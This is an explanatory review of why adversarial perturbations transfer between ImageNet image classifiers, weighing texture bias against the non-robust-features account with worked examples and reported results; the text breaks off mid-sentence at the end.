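# Why adversarial perturbations transfer between ImageNet models, and what texture has to do with it

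## Adversarial perturbations, transfer and texture: the background

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image recognition, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. Many perturbations computed for one model also work on others, including models with a different architecture (the design of the network's layers) and different training data. Researchers call this transfer. It is a security problem because an attacker can compute a perturbation on a model they own and use it against one they cannot inspect. It also raises the question of what separately trained networks have in common.

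Much of the research uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each have one of 1,000 labels, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". A classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph, outputs a score for every label, and predicts the label with the highest score. About 1.2 million of the photographs are for training, and researchers usually measure accuracy on a separate set of 50,000 validation images. ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this research, labels about 76% of the validation images correctly.

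### From a gradient to a perturbation

Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and shifts the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can turn the same calculation on the image. With the weights fixed, the gradient with respect to the pixels shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

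x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, ∇L is the gradient of the loss at that image, and ε is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full ε. Clipping then brings any value outside the valid range back into it.

Such tiny steps have a large effect because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m and there are n input values, the sign perturbation shifts the sum by εmn, because every term shifts it in the same direction. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel. The expected shift is then zero, and for weights of equal magnitude its typical size is εm√n. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which has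 150,528 values, that is nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the sign perturbation. In one demonstration, a step of the smallest size that an 8-bit image file can record changed the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, gave to a photograph.

Deep networks are not linear, so how far the argument applies to them is debatable. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gave evidence against its main assumption. An image and its sign-perturbed version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The formula is still an effective attack, whether or not the explanation is right.

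The sign method produces a perturbation for one image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed pattern can fool a network on most images. The algorithm goes through a set of photographs. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a photograph's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would fool the network, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result back to the permitted size. Patterns built from 10,000 training images changed the predicted label on 78 to 94% of the validation images, depending on the network.

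A perturbation generator is a network that outputs a perturbed version of any image in a single pass. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained generators by scaling their output to the permitted size, adding it to a photograph, feeding the sum to a fixed classifier and using the classifier's errors to adjust the generator's weights. A generator that receives the photograph produces a different perturbation for each image, while one that always receives the same noise pattern produces a universal perturbation. After training, the attacker no longer needs the classifier. The attacker can also train a generator on paintings or comics and then apply it to photographs. Most experiments on cross-domain transfer, in which the perturbation comes from images of another kind, work this way.

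### How to read a transfer figure

An attacker computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and then tries it on another, the target. (Some papers call these the "substitute" and the "victim".) The perturbation transfers if it also changes the target's answer, and most experiments count any change. Making the target give a particular wrong label is much harder. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a large 2017 study found that perturbations designed to produce a chosen label on one model rarely produce that label on another.

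The budget, also written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 10 lets each value change by at most 10, or about 4% of the range. According to a later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), people can often just make out a distortion of this size, so the literature calls such perturbations "quasi-imperceptible". Budgets of 16 (about 6%) and 32 (about 13%) are also common, and a rate measured at one budget is a poor guide to the rate at another.

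Papers also count success in different ways. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the first label was right. Loss of accuracy concerns only right answers. Suppose that a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 images correctly and that a perturbation then has the following effect:

| Before the perturbation | Images | Label changes | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
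| Correct | 760 | 300 | 460 |
| Wrong | 240 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 480 |

The fooling rate is 40%, since 400 labels changed, but accuracy falls by only 28 points, from 76% to 48%. The two figures differ because 100 of the changed labels were already wrong. Of these, 80 changed to another wrong label and 20 became correct by luck. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, uses a third measure, the success rate, which is the share of perturbed images whose predicted label differs from the true one. In the example it is 52%, although 24% of the images were already misclassified before the perturbation.

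A transfer figure needs a control, because any disturbance changes some labels, most easily where two labels had almost equal scores. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, tested plain Gaussian noise alongside their attacks. The noise changed ResNet-50's label on 18% of the validation images at a budget of 10, 26% at 16 and 47% at 32. A fooling rate of 50% would therefore be impressive at a budget of 10 but barely better than noise at 32. The fooling rate can also be much larger than the drop in accuracy. At a budget of 10, the noise lowered the network's accuracy by only about five points, to 70.7%.

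Shuffling is a stricter control than noise. A sign-based attack uses the whole budget at nearly every pixel, whereas most values in a noise pattern may fall well short of the limit, so the noise can be weaker overall. Shuffling the perturbation's own pixels at random keeps every value and changes only the arrangement. Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, did this with perturbations computed against an edge detector, a network that marks the outlines in a picture. At a budget of 16, these perturbations cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.6% to 37.2%, but only to 71.4% when their pixels were shuffled. Most of the damage therefore depends on the arrangement, but shuffling destroys both fine patterns and long contours, so this test cannot show which of them matters.

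### The first reports

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported adversarial perturbations and their transfer. They split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. The smallest perturbations that fooled a network trained on one half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network trained on the other, compared with 2.4% for noise. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Goodfellow and colleagues added that different models often give a perturbed image the same wrong label, which is hard to explain if each model has its own random flaws. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the finding beyond neural networks. A support vector machine, a much simpler kind of classifier, misclassified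 91% of the digits perturbed to fool a logistic regression. The researchers also trained surrogate models by querying image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 800 times each. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of the inputs they perturbed using the surrogates, and Google's misclassified 89%.

Those measurements used small images with few classes. On ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation computed on the network VGG-19 at a budget of 10 fooled five other networks on 54 to 74% of images. In a separate test on the network CaffeNet, a universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same overall magnitude.

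Attacks have become far stronger since then, and the way they improved is informative. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50 at a budget of 16 and tried them on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and on ViT, a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture. These are the success rates, in per cent, for three of the attacks:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
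|---|---|---|---|
| Sign method, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Sign method, ten smaller steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| OPS, a recent method | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

A ten-step attack fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than a one-step attack, because the perturbation overfits to peculiarities of the surrogate. OPS counters this overfitting by adding random perturbations and transformations during the computation. Only part of what fools one network therefore also fools many others, and a theory of transfer has to explain what that shared part is.

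### Texture, shape and the puzzle

Texture, the look of a surface such as fur, brick or elephant skin, is one candidate for the common part. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning that patches have the same statistics wherever in the region they lie. Shape refers to contours. Local shape is the contours of small parts, such as an ear or a wheel, and global shape is the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts.

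Researchers distinguish shape from texture in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues define object shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette. But their texture images include pictures of many bottles side by side. These pictures count as textures because their statistics are roughly the same everywhere, although a network could still use the contour of each bottle. Edges are also hard to classify. Edge detection began as a way to extract shape and discard texture, yet Cosgrove and Yuille's results suggested that some of their attacks on edges obscured texture more than others did. Papers that disagree about whether networks use texture may be using different names for the same small contours.

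The word also attaches to three separate things in research on transfer, and much confusion comes from running them together:

- **The texture in the images used to learn a perturbation.** Photographs of animals have plenty of it, and chest X-rays have little.
- **The texture of the perturbation itself.** It need not resemble the images it came from. One universal perturbation that Poursaeed and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs had a bird-like figure in one corner, while another, made under a limit on each pixel instead of on the total, spread across the whole image.
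- **The target's reliance on texture.** This is a property of the trained classifier, and it stays the same whatever images the attacker used.

A generator trained on smooth, grey images could therefore still output a richly textured pattern, and that pattern could fool a classifier that relies heavily on texture.

In 2019, Naseer and colleagues found that perturbations learned on chest X-rays fooled ImageNet classifiers more often than noise did. This was puzzling because they considered texture important for fooling these models and noted that X-rays have little of it.

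Four explanations of transfer are relevant to this result. The first is that ImageNet classifiers all rely on texture, so a perturbation that disrupts texture disrupts them all. The second is that the data contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Different models learn the same patterns, so the same perturbation fools them. The third, a geometric explanation, is that the loss gradients of two models at a given image point in similar directions, so a step that raises one loss tends to raise the other. The fourth is that separately trained models build similar internal representations, so a perturbation that distorts the representation in one model also distorts it in another.

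## First explanation: classifiers share a reliance on texture

The texture explanation grew out of an older question about why a network can label unseen photographs accurately and still fail after changes that no person would notice. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) suggested that training and test photographs have many superficial statistics in common, so a network can do well on both by learning those statistics and little about the objects. If so, adversarial perturbations would work by destroying these superficial cues.

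To see whether networks learn such statistics, Jo and Bengio filtered some spatial frequencies out of two collections of small images. People could still recognise the contents, but the networks' accuracy varied by up to 28 percentage points depending on how the test images were filtered. Making the networks more than twice as deep barely helped. Jo and Bengio did not attack the networks, so the link to adversarial perturbations remained a conjecture.

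### Local evidence is enough for ImageNet

A texture explanation needs a way to measure texture. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, built one from the internal responses of the network VGG-19. Each layer of a convolutional network has many filters, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position in the image. If F(i, k) is the response of filter i at position k, the layer's Gram matrix has the entries

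G(i, j) = Σₖ F(i, k)·F(j, k)

An entry is large when filters i and j respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur. Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a photograph. When the photograph showed a texture, the result looked like another sample of the same material. For photographs of objects, the result reproduced small regions but not the overall layout.

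They then trained a linear classifier to predict ImageNet labels from the Gram matrix of a late layer alone. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring ones, was 87.7%. The full network reached 88.6%, so discarding the layout lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the filters in late layers respond to fairly large regions, so this Gram matrix can also capture object parts, which few people would call texture.

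Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, set a strict limit on the size of the regions. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends only on a small square patch of the image. The network computes a score for each label in every patch, averages the scores over all patches, and predicts the label with the highest average, so the positions of the patches don't affect the prediction. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. With 33 by 33 pixels, it reached 87.6%.

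The highest-scoring patches show that the BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold their catch up for the camera. They identified flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. These cues include small shapes as well as textures.

BagNets show that local evidence can be enough to classify ImageNet images, but ordinary networks might still use other evidence. Brendel and Bethge tested this by giving VGG-16 photographs scrambled with the method of Gatys and colleagues. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images hard to recognise. The test favours VGG-16 because the method preserves statistics of the features that such networks compute. The test also works poorly for ResNets, so the result may not hold for them.

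### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether a network follows texture or shape when the two conflict. They first tested networks and people on simpler images with little or no texture: black silhouettes and line drawings made by an edge detector. The networks did much worse than people. However, networks do badly on most kinds of image that are absent from their training data, so the lack of texture might not have been the cause. The researchers needed more natural-looking images in which texture and shape conflicted.

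The researchers made the images with style transfer, which combines the layout of one image with the texture statistics of another. In their best-known example, a cat has the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%. The researchers had 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, divided among 16 categories such as bear, bottle, car and clock. They kept only pictures that all four networks they tested classified correctly. From these they generated 1,280 images, 80 for each category of shape. They excluded 80 images from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

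The measure that they used, the shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The study included nine experiments with 97 human observers and a total of 48,560 trials. Ten of the observers did the main cue-conflict test. They saw each image for a fraction of a second, then saw a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture.

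| | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| Human observers | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

Ten more observers still showed a substantial shape bias even though the researchers told them to ignore the shape and choose the texture. A ResNet trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, had about the same texture bias as one trained on ImageNet. The result was weaker when the researchers cut textures out along an object's silhouette instead of using style transfer, although they considered those images harder to interpret.

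Shape bias counts only the images for which the network chose the shape or the texture, so a network with a low shape bias may still have missed the texture in most of the images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) repeated the test with their own ResNet-50 in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, and it chose the shape for 11.7% of the images and the texture for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%, but its answer matched neither cue for about 40% of the images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the test's images show one or both cues unclearly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the networks rely mostly on local shape.

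Newer networks have not closed the gap on this test. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that shape bias typically lies between 20% and 40%, whatever the architecture or the amount of training data. However, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the features inside vision transformers separate an object from its background, and found that randomising the textures made no difference for several models. The two findings are compatible because a network can represent shape internally and still give it little weight when classifying an image.

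### Training without useful textures

To find out whether the bias comes from the architecture or the data, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so texture no longer gave any clue to the label. They had made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method, so a network was unlikely to do well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the quirks of one method.

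After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The same architecture can thus learn either strategy. BagNets provided a check that the repainting had really removed the local cues. These are the top-5 accuracies, in per cent, of networks trained and tested on the same collection:

| Network | Largest patch (pixels) | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
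| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |

A network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels can perform fairly well on ImageNet but very poorly on Stylized-ImageNet. Learning also transferred much better from Stylized-ImageNet to ImageNet than in the other direction. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, while the standard ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, reached only 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet.

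Hermann and colleagues looked for the part of ordinary training that produces the texture bias. They first trained networks to classify images with conflicting cues, by shape in some runs and by texture in others. In one set of images, each large letter was made of small copies of another letter, so naming the large letter (shape) and naming the small one (texture) differed only in scale. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the architecture did not prevent them from learning shape.

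A large part of the bias came from how the training program prepares the photographs. The standard method cuts out a random region, sometimes as little as 8% of the photograph, and enlarges it to full size. This often cuts off the object's outline but leaves its texture. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and VGG-16's rose from 11.2% to 15.8%. Other changes make texture a less reliable cue. With random crops still in place, distorting the colours of half the training images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 25.8%, blurring raised it to 25.2%, and adding noise raised it to 30.7%. Combining all these changes with larger crops and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by about five points.

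Architecture had much less influence. A ResNet-50 with local self-attention in place of every convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. (Self-attention, the basic operation of transformers, weights each position's neighbours by their content as well as their distance.) An ordinary ResNet-50 retained most of the shape information in its last convolutional features, but its final classification made little use of it. A linear classifier using those features could identify the shape category of a cue-conflict image 66% of the time and the texture category 81% of the time.

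The origin of the texture bias matters as much as its size in explaining transfer. If the bias comes from ImageNet and the usual way of training on it, it would affect nearly every ImageNet classifier, whereas a bias built into one architecture could explain transfer only between networks of that architecture. The strength of the bias still varies a good deal between models, since AlexNet's shape bias was more than twice that of VGG-16.

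### From texture to transfer

None of these experiments involved transfer. The argument that connects them to it runs as follows:

1. A classifier adds up evidence from small regions all over the image.
2. A faint pattern repeated across the image can add a little false evidence in every region.
3. Classifiers trained on ImageNet give weight to similar local patterns.
4. The same faint pattern therefore misleads many classifiers.

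A BagNet adds up local evidence by construction. If an attacker alters two patches that are far enough apart, the change in any label's score is exactly the sum of the changes each alteration would cause alone. Brendel and Bethge tested how closely ordinary networks match this by replacing patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. For VGG-16, the separate effects added up to roughly the joint effect once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The deeper and more accurate networks departed further from adding up evidence this way, so the premise fits older networks best.

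An attack on a BagNet is stronger when it repeats the same misleading pattern across the image. Suppose that a BagNet averages the scores of 400 patches and that a pattern raises the "elephant" score of each patch by a small amount d. The average then also rises by d. If the attacker alters only one patch, the average rises by d/400. Random noise raises the score in some patches and lowers it in others. If its effects also have size d and are independent, the average typically shifts by about d/20, which is d divided by the square root of 400. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to single pixels.

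Texture is also easier to alter than shape. An object's outline is often a strong edge, which a 4% change in pixel values cannot erase or move, but the fine detail of fur or skin may consist of differences no larger than the perturbation itself. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, Geirhos made a similar point about ordinary noise, saying that an object's shape survives a lot of noise while the local structure "gets distorted super fast".

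Some universal perturbations do look like repeated false evidence. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) describes patterns optimised to make networks classify images as "sea lion" or "shield", and the textures of sea lions and shields are visible in them. Controlling the scale of a universal perturbation's texture raised both its fooling rate and its transfer to other networks. This is better evidence than a resemblance because transfer changed when the researchers changed the texture. However, changing a pattern's scale also changes other properties, such as how many edges it contains.

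Brendel and Bethge used a BagNet to find the most informative parts of each photograph, then masked those parts for other networks. When they masked 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, ResNet-50's average probability for its top label fell to 26%. The best of four standard methods with access to ResNet-50's internals reduced it only to 38%. The BagNet's choices also worked better than those methods on VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. Networks that differ greatly in design therefore depend on the same places in a photograph. But masking cannot show whether they respond to the same pattern in those places. One network might use the texture around an eye and another the eye's outline, and masking that area would lower the probability each gives to its top label.

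Geirhos and colleagues measured how much networks rely on texture and how accurate they are under common distortions such as noise, fog and blur. They did not compute any adversarial perturbations, so they did not test the conclusion about transfer.

Even for common distortions, the results were mixed. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images was more robust than the standard one to noise, low contrast and most of the other distortions in the main set of tests, but less robust to blur. On ImageNet-C, a collection of 15 kinds of corrupted photograph, its mean corruption error was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7 (lower is better). Training on ordinary and stylized images together gave the best score, 69.3. Greater reliance on shape thus did not by itself make the network more robust to every distortion, and the more varied training images may explain part of the improvement.

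Resistance to noise is also weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, because an attack algorithm, unlike noise, follows the gradient to whatever the network is sensitive to. If the network has stopped using texture, the algorithm can target its shape cues instead. When The Register asked Geirhos about adversarial examples for *Object-recognition AI* (2019), he said they were "clearly pointing to the same problem" as the texture results, but that the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was still susceptible to them and that shape bias was "not a solution".

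The texture explanation of transfer can still hold even if a shape-biased network is vulnerable to attacks computed on it, because those attacks can exploit weaknesses that only this network has. The explanation concerns perturbations computed on a different network, the surrogate. If the surrogate relies on texture and the target does not, a perturbation could succeed completely on the surrogate and fail on the target.

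### What the explanation predicts

If shared reliance on texture causes transfer, then networks that rely less on texture should be harder to fool with perturbations computed on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. A fair test would compare networks with the same architecture at the same perturbation budget. It would also need a noise control, because training on stylized images makes a network more resistant to plain noise. Finally, it would have to account for errors the networks make on unperturbed images, since the ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images labels 60% of ordinary validation images correctly, compared with 76% for the standard version.

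Lu and colleagues had partial success by training networks on images that began blurred, grey and low in contrast and gradually became normal, imitating how a child's eyesight develops. This raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from about 34% to more than 80%. Its accuracy was 39% under a strong multi-step attack computed on the network itself, compared with 11% for a network with ordinary training. But they did not try perturbations from a surrogate, and the unusual training may have protected the network in ways unrelated to shape. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, found that shape-biased networks do not markedly resist universal perturbations.

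The explanation also implies that an attacker should not need a surrogate. If almost any strong texture adds false evidence, a texture drawn by a formula, with no gradient or optimisation, should fool many classifiers. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried this with two kinds of pattern from computer graphics: Perlin noise, which film-makers use to make artificial surfaces look natural, and Gabor noise, a dense scatter of small striped patches. With randomly chosen settings, a single pattern fooled the networks on more than half of the images on average, far more often than random noise that used the full budget at every pixel.

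Co and colleagues suggested that the networks are sensitive to "aggregations of low-level class-agnostic features". This agrees with the idea that faint evidence adds up across the image, but is a weaker claim than the usual texture explanation. Wavy bands are not the fur or skin of any particular animal, so the networks need not have mistaken them for another object's texture. The patterns are also full of edges, which the researchers deliberately packed close together, so they might fool a classifier that relied on small contours and ignored texture just as easily.

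## Second explanation: models learn the same fragile but predictive features

The success of Co and colleagues' computer-drawn patterns suggests that classifiers respond to something more general than texture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. A small perturbation can easily reverse the faint patterns, and other classifiers will probably learn the same ones because they are in the data.

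Better training would not stop a classifier from relying on faint patterns that really do predict the label, because ignoring them lowers accuracy. Earlier accounts mostly treated adversarial perturbations as accidents caused by overfitting or by the large number of pixels in an image, and better training might remove accidents of that kind.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues defined their terms for a problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scaled every feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one, and defined two quantities:

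usefulness = E[y·f(x)]

robust usefulness = E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)]

E is the average over the data, and δ ranges over the perturbations the attacker may use. A feature is useful if the first quantity is positive, meaning the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the second quantity is also positive, so it still points to the right label after the worst permitted change. For a useful but non-robust feature, the first quantity is clearly positive and the second is negative, so the attacker can make the feature point to the wrong label.

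To see how such a feature leads to transfer, suppose an image consists of only two numbers. The first, x₁, is a strong but noisy cue, and the second, x₂, is faint but reliable. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.2.

| | Average when y = +1 | Average when y = −1 | Standard deviation of the noise | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
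| x₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.89 | −0.89 |

The faint cue, x₂, is more useful than x₁, but a change of 0.2 reverses it. If the noise is normally distributed and independent, the most accurate linear classifier weights each number by its average for y = +1 divided by the variance of its noise. The weights are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for x₂.

Now train classifiers A and B on separate samples of 100 images. Sampling error of a typical size might give A averages of 1.1 and 0.095, and B averages of 0.9 and 0.105. If both estimate the noise correctly, A has weights of 1.1 and 38, and B has weights of 0.9 and 42. A typical image with y = +1 is (1, 0.1). An attacker who knows only A subtracts 0.2 from both numbers, because both of A's weights are positive, and gets (0.8, −0.1). Classifier C, which uses only x₁, is included for comparison:

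| Classifier | Score before | Score after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (surrogate) | 4.9 | −2.9 | 98.7 | 9 |
| B (target) | 5.1 | −3.5 | 98.7 | 6 |
| C (x₁ only) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 84 | 79 |

The attack that fools A also fools B, although the attacker never saw B or its training data. C resists the attack, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is almost 15 points lower, so training for accuracy alone would not produce a model like C.

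*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial perturbations, gives a real example in which two logistic regressions, trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s, learned similar weights and so had similar weaknesses. But linear examples can mislead. According to *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on a simple problem of this kind even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training data, which does not happen with real photographs.

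### Learning from wrong labels

In real photographs nobody can list the features in advance, so Ilyas and colleagues needed an indirect test. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and a subset of ImageNet that they had grouped into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, pick a new label and compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier predict it.
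3. Save the perturbed image with the new label. A picture that people still recognise as a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a fresh classifier on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The perturbations were tiny. Ilyas and colleagues limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, their limit would allow each value to change by about 2 on the scale of 0 to 255. They picked the new labels in two ways: at random, or by a fixed shift that moved every class to the next one in the list. These are the fresh classifiers' accuracies on ordinary test images, in per cent:

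| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. A classifier that had seen almost nothing but apparent mislabellings thus learned to recognise ordinary images.

The two-number example shows how this is possible. We perturb a typical image with y = −1 from (−1, −0.1) to (−0.8, 0.1) and label it +1, then do the reverse with the other class. A new classifier trained on these images learns weights of −0.8 for x₁ and 40 for x₂. Its weight for x₁ has the wrong sign, but it has learned the faint cue, x₂, from the perturbations, so it still gives an ordinary image (1, 0.1) a score of 3.2 and labels 93% of ordinary images correctly.

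Suppose instead that x₂ were pure noise and that the first classifier relied on it only because it had overfit. Perturbing x₂ would still fool that classifier, and the new one would still learn to use x₂, but this would not help with ordinary images, where x₂ is unrelated to the label. The new classifier's accuracy would be about 42%, worse than guessing. So when a new classifier succeeds on ordinary images, the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real members of the class.

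When the labels are random, a classifier might still learn from robust features, because a small perturbation can't reverse them but can move them slightly towards the new label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that this effect accounts for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. The fixed label shift avoids this problem, because the obvious features of a dog then consistently go with the wrong label, and learning them lowers the test accuracy. The 43.7% from the fixed shift is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from random labels, although it is lower.

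Two further checks by Ilyas and colleagues support this reading. When they scored the CIFAR-10 classifier on shifted labels, where "cat" might be the correct answer for a dog, it got only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones. They then computed the perturbations on a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on perturbed images to resist them. The fresh classifier now got 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as expected if those perturbations contained few fragile features to learn from.

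The result also held up when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones.

The experiment has held up better than the formal definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. The original team's reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), accepts this but argues that such mixtures cannot explain the experiment's results. A perturbation would reverse only the fragile part, so a classifier trained with shifted labels would link the robust part to the wrong class and do poorly on the test set.

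Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They built a training set whose images kept mainly the features that an adversarially trained classifier used, then trained a new classifier on it in the ordinary way. At half the earlier limit on the total change, the new classifier labelled 48% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 4% for a standard classifier. But in Crawford and colleagues' version, accuracy fell from 42.2% at a perturbation budget of 3 to 2.0% at a budget of 8, where the adversarially trained classifier still reached 61.6%. They concluded that the cleaned images still contained fragile features.

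### From learning to transfer

The experiments so far show that perturbations contain class information, but they don't yet explain transfer. To connect the two, Ilyas and colleagues computed perturbations on one ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on the perturbed images with shifted labels. An architecture that learns a lot from these images can presumably pick up the fragile features that ResNet-50 uses, so an ordinary classifier with that architecture should be easy to fool with ResNet-50's perturbations. As predicted, the architectures that scored higher on ordinary test images after this training were also the ones whose ordinary classifiers were fooled more often. The pattern was the same when they counted only cases in which the target model gave the wrong label that the attacker wanted.

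This correlation is weak evidence because it rests on five data points from a single surrogate, and it doesn't show the cause. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might have similar gradients or internal representations, and either could help it learn from ResNet-50's perturbations and also make it easier to fool with them. A stronger test would keep the architecture fixed, vary the perturbations, and check whether learning and transfer rise and fall together.

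Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, provided such a test, although he meant it as an objection. He looked for perturbations that fool one network f and no other. Alongside f he trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ with the same architecture, ResNet-18, and different random starting weights. For an image with true label y and a chosen wrong label t, he minimised

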